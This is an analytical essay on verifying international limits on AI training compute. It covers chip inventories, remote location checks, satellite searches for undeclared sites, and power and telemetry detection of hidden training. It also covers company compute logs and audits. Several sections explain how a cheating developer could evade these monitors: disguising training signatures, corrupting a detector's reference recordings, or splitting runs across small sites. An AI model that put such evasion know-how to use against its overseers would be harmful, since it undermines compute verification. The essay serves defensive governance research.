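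A visit shows where the chips are on only one day, so Scher and Thiergart suggest security cameras to show whether declared chips leave the building between visits. They think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if they had access. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear material with cameras in housings that reveal tampering. A data centre could try to replace the video with a live AI-generated fake, so inspectors would control the encrypted feed and ask staff to do unscripted things on camera. Laser scanners could also monitor the perimeter, so a data centre that wanted to cheat would have to fool another system.

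BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. If 1 per cent of the chips on a list are missing, BIS would need about 298 requests for a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of them, by the same calculation as for random checks. A developer with a million chips would replace 4,500 in a normal year, so 298 requests would be a small addition. If only 0.1 per cent are missing, BIS would need about 3,000 requests, which is still feasible. Compared with other methods for confirming a list, this one seems to give unusually high assurance for the effort, though the offices that receive the chips would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a forgery.

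Remote location checks are cheaper per chip. A trusted server at a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with its secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop, and the network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Developers have built a rough prototype for the H100, and Nvidia is working on its own version.

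An owner can delay replies to obscure where a chip is, or use unusually fast private links to make it appear closer than it is. Someone who extracts a chip's key can answer for it from anywhere. The method also doesn't work during shipping and storage, because the chip has to be running. Nor does a chip's location show an inspector checking a compute budget who is using it, since its owner can lease it to someone else without moving it.

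The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would have the Commerce Department require location verification for exported advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* still described it as a proposal in September. Because the bill concerns exports, it would do little to help someone inspecting a developer that keeps all its chips in the United States.

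### Sites that nobody declared

All of these checks start from a list, so they can't find a data centre whose owner kept it off the list from the start. Inspectors can look for such sites by satellite or by their electricity supply. The largest data centres are easy enough to study from outside. For example, Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

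Smaller sites are harder to find. Satellite detection becomes reliable at 10 megawatts, which is enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but newer chips do more calculation per watt. If 15 million H100-equivalents draw a little over 10 gigawatts, then 10 megawatts supports nearly 15,000 of them on average, and more with the latest chips. A search that only finds sites above a fixed power level therefore misses more compute each year.

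Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make the chips, so inspectors can follow them from the factory, whereas a secret data centre could be anywhere.

### The missing 1.5 per cent

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, imagines the United States and China agreeing to locate all their AI chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but isn't a listed author, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the team thinks it could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, a figure he attributes to the plan's supplement on covert projects. The main text is slightly more optimistic. In it, according to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), each side is confident within a year that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent.

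In the scenario, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare their holdings first. Within a year, the count covers every company with more than about 2,800 H100-equivalents, which by then is 0.001 per cent of the world's compute. Investigators can't trace about 1 per cent of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or owners had retired the chips. Analysts later use satellite images to find data centres holding half of the untraced chips, and the governments offer cash and amnesty for the rest.

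These figures are forecasts of what two cooperating governments could do. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, writes that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they "continue to have substantial uncertainty". Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan needs declarations and new equipment covering about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute, while many of the inspection systems it relies on don't exist yet. Epoch AI also estimates that smuggled chips make up 3 per cent of the stock, which is higher than the plan's figure of 1 per cent for untraceable sales. The two figures are compatible if inspectors find many of the smuggled chips in large Chinese data centres. Growth in the total stock would also help reconcile them, since 660,000 H100-equivalents would be about 1 per cent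 of a stock of 60 million.

Alexander concludes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips under inspection, but that doesn't follow from finding 98.5 per cent of all chips, because the missing ones could be concentrated in China. At the end of 2025, 1.5 per cent of the world's stock was about 300,000 H100-equivalents. China had roughly 2 million, so if all the missing chips were there, they would have been 15 per cent of its compute.

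In a stock of 60 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5 per cent is 900,000. In the worst case, all of them work and one organisation controls them, and at 40 per cent utilisation they could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three days.

Even so, Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project calculated that a covert project with the missing chips would take more than a decade to achieve an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. Larsen's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. If these estimates are roughly right, an inventory that misses far too many chips to enforce a fixed limit on run size can still be complete enough to keep a secret project well behind.

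### Training across many small sites

Anyone hiding 900,000 H100-equivalents would find it hard to keep them at one site. The chips would draw about 600 megawatts, and satellites can reliably detect sites that draw about 10 megawatts or more. Staying below that level would mean splitting the chips among at least 60 sites, and chips at different sites exchange data much more slowly than chips in one building.

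Nobody has yet trained a very large model this way. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, from July 2026, puts the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. Even that run used proper AI chips, spread across different locations. If a frontier run takes 10²⁷ FLOP, the decentralised run used about 10²⁴, a hundredth of the run limit.

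This is only weak evidence for ignoring small sites for now. Anyone who can afford enough chips for a frontier run can currently put them in one data centre, so there has been little reason to split a run across smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart expect that a ban on large runs would give people a reason to do so. They suggest that a well-resourced state might combine sites of 5,000 chips, for example, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

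How safe it is to ignore such sites depends on how much of the chips' output the slow links waste. For the missing 900,000 H100-equivalents, at 40 per cent utilization before any such waste, the possibilities over 90 days are roughly these:

| Arrangement | Largest single run | Chip-hours used |
|---|---|---|
| One group with fast links | 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.9 billion |
| Many sites, 90% of output wasted | 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.9 billion |
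| Many sites, 99% of output wasted | 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.9 billion |
| 180 sites of 5,000 chips, each working alone | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.9 billion |

A cheat who wastes 90 per cent of the output still exceeds the run limit almost threefold. At 99 per cent waste, the run falls well short in 90 days, though it would just pass 10²⁶ FLOP if it continued for a year. With fewer chips, the losses matter more. Seven sites of 5,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in 90 days if the links wasted nothing, but at 90 per cent waste it would take 65 sites. An inspector who has accounted for nearly all the chips can therefore ignore small sites with some confidence, because a cheat would struggle to fill 65 of them. But if hundreds of thousands of chips are missing, a careful cheat would put them in small sites.

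A lower cut-off for monitoring makes it harder to combine unmonitored sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would allow at most 16 H100-equivalents in an unmonitored facility, so a 90-day run would need about 2,000 facilities, even with perfect links between them. Inspectors can probably leave out ordinary consumer devices. Astral Codex Ten cites the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, too many to use in secret.

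The last column of the table is the same in every row because slow links don't reduce the time the chips are in use. Under a compute budget, those hours count in full wherever the chips are. Scattering the chips also does much less harm to experiments than to a large run. A team testing a training method on 500 chips doesn't need a fast link to the next building, and 180 sites could run 1,800 such tests at once. Over a year, the missing chips would supply 7.9 billion chip-hours, about four and a half times the development budget of the million-chip developer in the earlier example.

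## Laboratory tests of measuring what chips are doing

An inspector with a complete list of chips knows how many chip-hours a developer had, but not what the developer did with them. Nvidia's monitoring software reports how much of the time a chip is active, but an active chip can spend most of that time waiting for data. Utilization of a chip's arithmetic capacity ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90, so one busy hour can contain ninety times as many operations as another.

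Some of those operations are repeats, as in Scher and Thiergart's example of a 10²⁵ FLOP run that really took 1.5 × 10²⁵. Engineers therefore distinguish two kinds of utilization:

model utilization = operations the job requires ÷ operations possible at peak speed

hardware utilization = operations the chips perform ÷ operations possible at peak speed

If the chips in the example could have performed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at peak speed in the same time, model utilization was 33 per cent and hardware utilization was 50 per cent. The difference matters to an inspector because a declaration usually gives only the operations the job requires, while a power meter's reading reflects every operation, including repeated ones. Chips normally repeat no operations during inference, so the two figures are the same.

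### Three ways to account for compute from outside

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to account for compute with sensors outside the chips, where the developer's software can't alter the readings. All three require the inspector to verify separately that the declared jobs ran.

The simplest is to assume that the developer ran its declared jobs efficiently. The inspector counts the hours in which chips were active and compares them with

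explained chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × model utilization)

The main source of error is the utilization figure. Because the inspector uses a high estimate, the error mainly affects honest developers whose utilization is lower. They may have a good reason for this, since a service that has to answer users quickly often gives up some efficiency, but they would have to prove that the reason for their low utilization was innocent.

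The inspector could instead infer the number of operations from electricity use:

total operations = ∫ power(t) × operations per joule(t) dt

explained operations = declared operations × (hardware utilization ÷ model utilization)

The integral adds up the energy used at each moment, converted into operations. The ratio in the second line allows for repeated operations. The strictest ratio, 1, allows none and would leave the honest developer in the example unable to explain a third of its operations. That developer could stop repeating operations, but Baker and colleagues say this would make training substantially less efficient. If the inspector allows a ratio of 1.5, a developer that repeats nothing can hide work equal to half of what it declares. Converting joules to operations is a second source of error, and it mostly works against the inspector, because a cheat can choose work that uses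 little energy.

The third option doesn't involve counting operations at all. Each job leaves a physical signature, such as a pattern of power draw or data traffic over time, and the inspector checks whether the measurements match:

explained chip-hours = chip-hours that show the expected signature of a verified job

The inspector can learn the signature by running the job on separate, secured chips or by modelling it. The main risk is that different work produces the same signature. Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer could run a job in fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature, giving the inspector a false total. Honest developers would face the opposite error when their ordinary work changes and no longer matches the expected signature.

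An inspector can't apply all the strictest assumptions at once. Efficient training usually involves repeats, so a developer can't both train as efficiently as possible and repeat nothing. Combining signatures with the efficiency assumption is more promising. If a developer finds a way to raise its utilization above the inspector's figure, the method might also alter the signature and alert the inspector.

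### Measuring the amount of work

A chip's power draw is hard to convert into a count of operations, because the energy used per operation varies a lot. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this energy on an A100, the generation of Nvidia chip before the H100. They ran one type of matrix calculation in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory location. The number format alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, the data by a factor of a little under two, and the memory location by only 4 per cent.

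They then derived the largest amount of hidden computation that a power reading can't rule out, as a share β of what the machine could do at peak speed:

β = the smaller of [h × (r₁ − r₀) ÷ r + b] and [(1 − h) × γ]

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity used by declared work. A declared operation uses between r₀ and r₁ of energy, and a hidden operation uses at least r. The term b covers uncertainty about a chip's idle power, and γ is the speed of hidden work relative to declared work. The first bracket takes the energy that the inspector can't attribute and converts it to operations. The second is the machine time left over.

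Suppose the inspector has confirmed the number format of the declared work, which takes up 42 per cent of capacity. On the A100, r₁ was 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), r₀ was 1.10 and r was 0.51. With b at 0.26 and γ at 2, both brackets come to about 1.16. The inspector therefore can't use the power reading to rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of what the machine could do at full speed. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the hidden work may use a faster number format.

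That is an upper limit, which a real job may never reach. But Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of real runs that used the same total energy, and in one pair the hidden work came to 41 per cent of the machine's capacity. So a power meter alone is a poor way to count operations, even if the inspector knows the declared number format.

The ceiling falls as the inspector learns more. Re-running the declared jobs on trusted chips lowers it to 34 per cent if the inspector also knows the clock speed of the developer's chips, which no deployed method can verify. Without the clock speed, the ceiling stays at around 100 per cent. If the inspector can also assume that hidden work uses at least as much energy as the realistic model calculations that Kimpson and colleagues measured, the ceiling drops to 7.1 per cent. Assuming that the chip was never idle and cold lowers it to 5.9 per cent.

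Even an error of 5.9 per cent is small enough only for some fleets. If it held for H100s, 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP could go unaccounted for on 100,000 chips over 90 days, which is less than half the run limit. Over a year, the unaccounted compute could be enough for almost two forbidden runs, or about eighteen with a million chips. These figures are rough, because Kimpson and colleagues measured one chip at a time and say that extending the formula to a whole facility is an open problem.

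Two smaller experiments had better results under easier conditions. *Estimating LLM training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* used a hobbyist-sized Nvidia computer and estimated the operations in honest training jobs with a mean error of 4.5 per cent. *Flop around and find out LLM training workload size*, a later paper by the same researcher, used two V100s, an older data-centre chip. Across 88 training configurations, a simple formula using power alone had a median error of 12.9 per cent. Adding memory activity and traffic between the chips raised the formula's error to 15.1 per cent, but a small neural network using all the signals reduced it to 10.4 per cent.

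Each of these experiments used only one number format, which removed the largest source of variation that Kimpson and colleagues found. The researcher also calibrated the estimators on jobs similar to those in the tests. When the researcher designed jobs to fool the V100 estimator, the median error rose to about 25 per cent, and the worst estimate was 41 per cent too low.

An inspector enforcing a run limit could tolerate an error of that size. A run at the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, underestimated by 41 per cent, would read as 5.9 × 10²⁵. The inspector could therefore investigate any training job that reads higher, and only developers with fairly large runs would have to supply further evidence. The same errors are much more damaging when enforcing a compute budget. The Jetson estimator was almost unbiased on honest work, so its errors would mostly cancel over many jobs, but a cheating developer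 would push all the errors in the same direction. If a developer with a million H100s could keep every reading 25 per cent too low for a year, it would hide about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Recognising the kind of work

Training is easier to recognise than to measure because it includes steps that inference lacks. After the model processes data in a forward pass, a backward pass through the model calculates how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. The optimizer update then changes the parameters.

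Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They sampled the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of the other work as training.

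Rahman and Tajdari also disguised training using twenty families of techniques, alternately improving the disguises and the classifier over five rounds. When they tested the classifier on a family excluded from its training data, its accuracy averaged 92 per cent, but ranged from 43 to 87 per cent on the hardest cases. It did best on jobs that used several chips, detecting at least 99.6 per cent of them. This is encouraging for detecting large runs, but the largest of these jobs used eight chips, whereas a run at the limit might use 32,000.

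The readings come from software that the developer controls, so Rahman and Tajdari have to assume that some hardware protection prevents tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an H200, a later version of the H100. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work from five-second recordings with 97 per cent accuracy when tested on AI models it had not been trained on.

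Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises, each with a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises and between 48 and 88 per cent under the fourth. Adding a rule that detects the optimizer update raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98 per cent. On the four models for which they measured the slowdown, the disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The experiment used only one chip, as did *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, so neither shows how well recognition works when thousands of chips share a job.

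An inspector looking for one large run could find it even with the 43 per cent figure by checking more chips, since one detection is enough. The extra checks would help less if the same disguise fooled the classifier on every chip.

The budget inspector has to add up all the results. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent of chip-hours, and a developer uses 10 per cent for open training and 15 per cent for disguised training. If the classifier detects 43 per cent of the disguised part, and the inspector corrects for the classifier's usual error rates, the estimate is about 16 per cent, well below the limit, although the true total of 25 per cent exceeds it by a quarter.

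### Comparing a chip with its declared work

Inspectors who use a classifier have to guess in advance what prohibited work might look like. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson instead trained a monitor only on permitted work and had it flag anything different, which is close to Baker and colleagues' signature option. The permitted work was inference (reading prompts and generating text) plus idle time.

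Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200, again with a probe outside the chip, and included five kinds of disguised training. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows of prohibited training, disguised or not. In a separate test that ran continuously over one day, Kimpson hid training inside declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 scored episodes, which lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

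These are the best results of any experiment, but the test was narrow. Kimpson used a single model with 168 million parameters, whereas the model in the earlier example of a 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP run had 400 billion. The continuous test covered only one of the five disguises, and none of the five changed in response to the monitor. A company that serves many models under changing demand would also have far more kinds of permitted work to record.

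The monitor learns from recordings of permitted work, called the reference, which also set its alarm level. If the inspector leaves a declared job out of the reference altogether, the mistake is easy to spot. When idle time was left out, for example, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time that the chip was idle.

A corrupt reference is much worse, because it causes the silent failure described earlier. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm level, after which the monitor detected none of the hidden run that most resembled permitted work. It still flagged more than 99 per cent of ordinary training, so an inspector who tested it with an ordinary training job would have thought it was working. A useful test job has to resemble permitted work as closely as a cheat's hidden work would. The monitor also failed when training made up 7 per cent of the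 material it learns from, missing every window of a separate run of the same kind.

Kimpson concludes that inspectors have to witness the recording and make sure that the developer can't train during it. They also have to come back on other days, because a reference made from a few minutes of one session flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of inference on other days.

This weakness matters because both rules permit some training, which a developer would have to include in the reference. The monitor might then accept any similar training, even if the developer had not declared it. The method therefore seems best suited to chips that a developer has set aside for inference, where any training is a violation. For chips that are allowed to train up to a limit, the inspector still needs to measure how much training they do.

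### From one false alarm to 270,000 a day

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is quite tolerable for a single chip. With 100,000 separately monitored chips, the same rate gives

100,000 × 24 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 270,000 alarms a day

No inspectorate could investigate that many, but the figure is an extrapolation from a single alarm in 8.8 hours. If false alarms occur independently, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7,000 to 1.5 million a day across the fleet.

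The alarm also came while the chip was idle, which it was for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no alarms in the remaining half-hour or so of declared inference, but Kimpson calculates that such a short test can't rule out a rate as high as 6.3 alarms an hour. For 100,000 busy chips, that would be 15 million alarms a day. The easiest way to improve the estimate would be to monitor ordinary inference for a few weeks, which requires no hidden training.

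Grouping chips could greatly reduce the number of false alarms. A large run uses thousands of chips at once, so an inspector could ignore an alarm on one chip and respond only when, say, at least four of the eight chips in a server are in alarm together. If each chip is falsely in alarm 0.1 per cent of the time, the upper end of Kimpson's range for idle time, and the chips' alarms are independent, the chance that at least four in a server coincide at a given moment is about 7 in 100 billion. With alarms that last ten seconds, 100,000 chips would produce about one false group alarm a month.

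Real chips are not independent, though, because those in one server often run the same job, and a software update might set off all eight. An experiment on one chip can't show how often that would happen, so the benefit of grouping remains a guess until someone repeats the test on a cluster.

Inspectors could also use fewer sensors, each covering a group of chips. Baker and colleagues note that measuring each chip precisely may require changes to server design, while a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data centre, though they expect these coarser readings to have larger errors. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations of a facility with a single meter, the operator's most effective disguise still failed in at least 87 per cent of day-long runs. The false-alarm rate was 0.1 per cent, or about one false alarm per data centre every three years if the inspector assessed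 each day separately. In small training experiments, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result.

The single meter detects the rhythm of training, in which thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second. Other equipment with a similar rhythm can set it off. More importantly for a budget, Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm to ignore smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, which always used a tenth of the simulated facility's peak AI power. That is sensible under a run limit, because the smaller jobs are legal, but an inspector enforcing a budget has to count them. Requiring four chips out of eight to agree would also miss an experiment on one or two chips.

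A second detector could help inspectors confirm alarms without ignoring small jobs. On the day of the continuous test, Kimpson also ran a classifier that had learned from examples of training. It raised three false alarms, all during inference, while the signature monitor raised one, during idle time. Both detectors found all 188 episodes, so an inspector who acted only when they agreed would have missed none and had no false alarms that day. The test covered only one day on one chip, so it is weak evidence that the two methods make different mistakes.

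Retraining a classifier to catch more disguises can make it wrongly flag honest developers. Kimpson applied Gargiulo and Kulp's method to the new recordings. The version trained on disguised training runs caught a hidden run that the original had missed completely. But it also labelled as training every window in which the model was processing prompts, compared with only 2.4 per cent for the original. A company could therefore trigger constant false alarms by serving its customers.

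### Combining kind and amount

To enforce a budget in FLOP, an inspector has to recognise which jobs count and then measure their operations. Experiments on recognising jobs are further along than experiments on measuring operations, which is another reason to prefer a budget in chip-hours. If sensors can show that a chip spent six hours training, the inspector can record six chip-hours without knowing how many operations it performed. Counting chip-hours gets harder when a chip runs two jobs at once, because the inspector can recognise both without knowing how to divide the time between them.

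Enforcing a limit on the FLOP used in a training run also requires some measurement, but the inspector can begin by recognising training and counting the chips involved. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and a high estimate of utilization gives a rough upper bound on the run's FLOP. Only runs whose upper bound exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP need closer measurement.

An inspector who could recognise all training perfectly would still not know how much compute went to model development in total. AI 2027 forecast that the leading developer would spend 20 per cent of its compute on synthetic data. Generating that data is inference, as is answering customers, and the chips may draw the same current for both. To tell them apart, the inspector needs the developer's own records of who requested the work and where the output went.

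## Company logs and audits as evidence on matching every job

Developers' own records can show who requested a job and why, but an inspector needs some way to check them. Dean and Larsen give the fullest specification of such records, which they call Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures (VCAD). A company would keep a database of its jobs and regularly publish what share of its compute goes to each purpose. They published the proposal quickly and say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

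A developer with a million H100-equivalents has 720 million H100-hours available in a 30-day month, and the auditor has to account for all of them.

### What the company writes down

VCAD sorts jobs into research and development, external inference (serving customers), internal inference (for staff and the company's own AI agents) and monitoring. Beyond the chip-hours, chip type and time window, the fields depend on the type of job:

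| Type of job | User | Content | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner | Code and datasets | Jobs and AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
| External inference | Customer's account or access key | Model, tokens and usually the transcript | Whether it feeds into training |
| Internal inference | Access key | Model, tokens and usually the transcript | Whether it feeds into training, and any AI research jobs it launched |
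| Monitoring | Owner | Model, tokens and usually the transcript | The jobs it monitors |

The links help distinguish synthetic data from answers to customers, which sensors can't do. The log lists a different user for each and records whether the output went into training. The training record can become wrong later. If a company decides in March to train on conversations from February, it has to correct February's records, and the auditor has to trace training datasets back to the inference that produced them.

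### Converting the chips

The developer next converts all its chip-hours to H100-equivalents. Suppose it has 400,000 H100s and 240,000 newer chips, and the regulator counts each newer chip as 2.5 H100s, for a total of one million. If 60,000 of the newer chips do all the capabilities research, that research takes 15 per cent of the developer's compute. But if a newer chip is worth three H100s, the research takes 180,000 out of 1.12 million, or 16.1 per cent. The error would cancel if the developer spread both kinds of chip evenly across all its work, so a developer can understate its research most by running it on the chips that the ratio undervalues.

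No single ratio between chips suits every job. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give Nvidia's H800 a peak speed of 0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.51 × 10¹⁵ in 8-bit. A rival chip that matched the H800 at 16 bits but had no faster 8-bit mode would count as one H800 on the first measure and about two-thirds of one on the second. Chips with the same peak speed can also perform differently. The H800 has the same peak as the H100 but slower memory and links between chips, so Denain and Wu assume that it achieves lower utilization. VCAD would have companies publish their ratios, which would at least let outsiders dispute them.

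### Idle chips and the missing hours

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented disclosure. Its shares are an example and don't measure any company. Applied to the million-chip fleet, they give this ledger for the month:

| Category | Share | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | 461 million |
| Serving customers | 19% | 137 million |
| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2% | 14 million |
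| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 29 million |
| Other research | 4% | 29 million |
| Idle | 7% | 50 million |

Even this short ledger is ambiguous. Dean and Larsen define the traffic that feeds into training as part of serving customers, but the shares add up to 100 per cent only if that traffic is counted separately. Their site puts capabilities research at 66 per cent in the same example, which fits if the extra 2 per cent counts as capabilities. Under a 15 per cent cap, those two points would be more than an eighth of the allowance.

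The example has no line for unexplained compute. If the developer calculates idle time by subtracting the logged jobs from the total, the ledger balances every month, even when a job is missing. The auditor therefore has to measure idle time separately, from chip activity or electricity readings. Idle time also needs a careful definition. Denain and Wu note that chips used for experiments often wait between runs or while someone fixes a bug. A developer under a cap would want to count those hours as idle, although the chips were unavailable for other work.

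Suppose the auditor's readings confirm 28 million of the 50 million idle hours, leaving 22 million to investigate. Installation records show that 25,000 H100-equivalents sat in new racks for 15 days before anyone switched them on, which accounts for 9 million. The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, lists crashed jobs missing from the log, and these account for another 6 million. That leaves 7 million hours unexplained, about 1 per cent of capacity.

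At 40 per cent utilization, the missing 7 million H100-hours yield about 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the run limit. An inspector looking for a forbidden run could accept a gap of this size for one month, but would have to keep a running total, because a developer could hide a slow run across ten such months. A 15 per cent cap on capabilities research would allow 108 million hours that month, and the missing hours are 6.5 per cent of that. VCAD would have the company publish any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve, along with an estimated error rate.

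### Matching the log to the bills

Invoices are useful because someone other than the developer issues them, but a dollar total is a poor measure of chip-hours. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In an earlier analysis of OpenAI, Epoch AI assumed cloud prices of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. At those prices, $10 billion buys 3.3 billion to 6.7 billion hours, so the auditor needs invoices that list the hours for each type of chip. A company may also pay for reserved chips while they are idle, in which case the invoice confirms its capacity but is weak evidence of use.

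Public accounts are even less suitable for reconciliation. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's filing divides a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of the year by purpose, but only in dollars and very broad categories. Most went to research and development, and less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that the filing doesn't list what Anthropic paid each of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that Anthropic hasn't filed its contracts to buy computing power from them. An outsider therefore can't match Anthropic's total to its suppliers' records, though an auditor with access to both sets of records could.

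Bills also omit hardware the developer owns. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported what it paid outside companies for research computing, but Denain and Wu found no separate figure for the research hardware it owns. The auditor has to use the inventory to add owned chips to the total.

### The cloud company's records

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company has a second set of records. Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments use cloud companies as record keepers, since these companies already collect data for billing, marketing, improving their services and meeting legal obligations. They would apply the same rules to developers that run their own data centres or belong to a company that does, so that a company couldn't avoid record keeping by treating its use as internal.

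*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a procedure in which a cloud company would report twice a year how much compute it had supplied to each customer, perhaps only for large customers in places with a high risk of forbidden uses. The company would calculate each job's compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, utilization and active time. It would then add up each customer's jobs and compare the total with the chip-hours billed. This should reveal jobs that are missing from the log or listed twice.

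The comparison is weaker when the cloud company can't measure utilization. One fallback in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* is to multiply the billed chip-hours by a standard utilization figure. Comparing the result with the bills adds nothing, because it was calculated from them. An independent check would need electricity readings or the scheduler's records. Even then, a match between hours and bills wouldn't test the utilization figure.

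The paper rates these audits as new to export control, moderately effective and relatively invasive. A customer could divide its work among several cloud companies, so the paper suggests that the companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud. The audits are also slow, and even the two-week disclosure schedule that Dean and Larsen suggest would give a million H100s time to perform 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 per cent utilization. Audits and disclosures can both document a forbidden run, but too late to stop it.

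### Using the same log to find large runs

An inspector enforcing a run limit of 10²⁶ FLOP needs far less of the log. An H100 at its peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would take 27.8 million hours to reach that limit, so any job that uses fewer H100-hours is within it, however efficiently it runs. At most 25 jobs above that size fit in the month's 720 million H100-hours. The inspector can set the smaller jobs aside after checking that they aren't pieces of a larger run, and needs to keep a running total for runs that continue into the next month.

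Finding the pieces of a split training run depends on the links between jobs. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, one research job takes 96,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Even if each of those hours counts as three H100-hours, it would take almost a hundred such jobs to reach 27.8 million H100-hours. VCAD's research entries record which job started which, so an inspector can add related jobs together. But a developer could start each piece of a run by hand, which would leave no such link, and the entries have no field for the model. A log used to enforce a run limit should also record which saved model each job began with and which one it produced, because a split run has to pass its parameters from one piece to the next.

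The inspector doesn't have to read customers' transcripts or decide whether a research project concerns safety. Lifland argues that even a rule requiring approval for individual runs depends on VCAD, because a developer could train on compute that the auditors don't see. This argument supports counting the hours, but not necessarily sorting them all by purpose. In the example month, the 7 million unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden run even at full speed, whatever the split between capabilities and safety.

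### How much development happens outside the largest runs

OpenAI's 2024 spending gives some idea of how much compute a run limit leaves out. Epoch AI used press reports of $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, the last spread over "multiple years". Assuming this meant two years, Epoch AI doubled the research figure to $2 billion. It couldn't tell how OpenAI distinguished training from research, so it combined them into $5 billion for research and development. The reported figures came from documents OpenAI showed investors in September, so they included projections for the last quarter.

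Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40 per cent utilization, even the low ends of those ranges give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just over the run limit of 10²⁶. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o was 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and among the other models only the video generator Sora Turbo had a range that reached 10²⁶. The limit would therefore probably have applied to the final run of just one released model.

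The other 90 per cent of spending may include some runs above the limit, because developers also train models that they never release. The final runs' share of spending also understates their share of FLOP, because experiments usually achieve lower utilization. If utilization were 40 per cent in final runs and 20 per cent in everything else, 9.6 per cent of the spending would pay for about 17.5 per cent of the FLOP, still leaving more than four-fifths outside the final runs.

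Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese developers that published accounts when they joined the stock market. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of spending on research and development compute at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure is quite uncertain because about 40 per cent of the company's training cost comes from a single video model, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the figure would be about 12 per cent.

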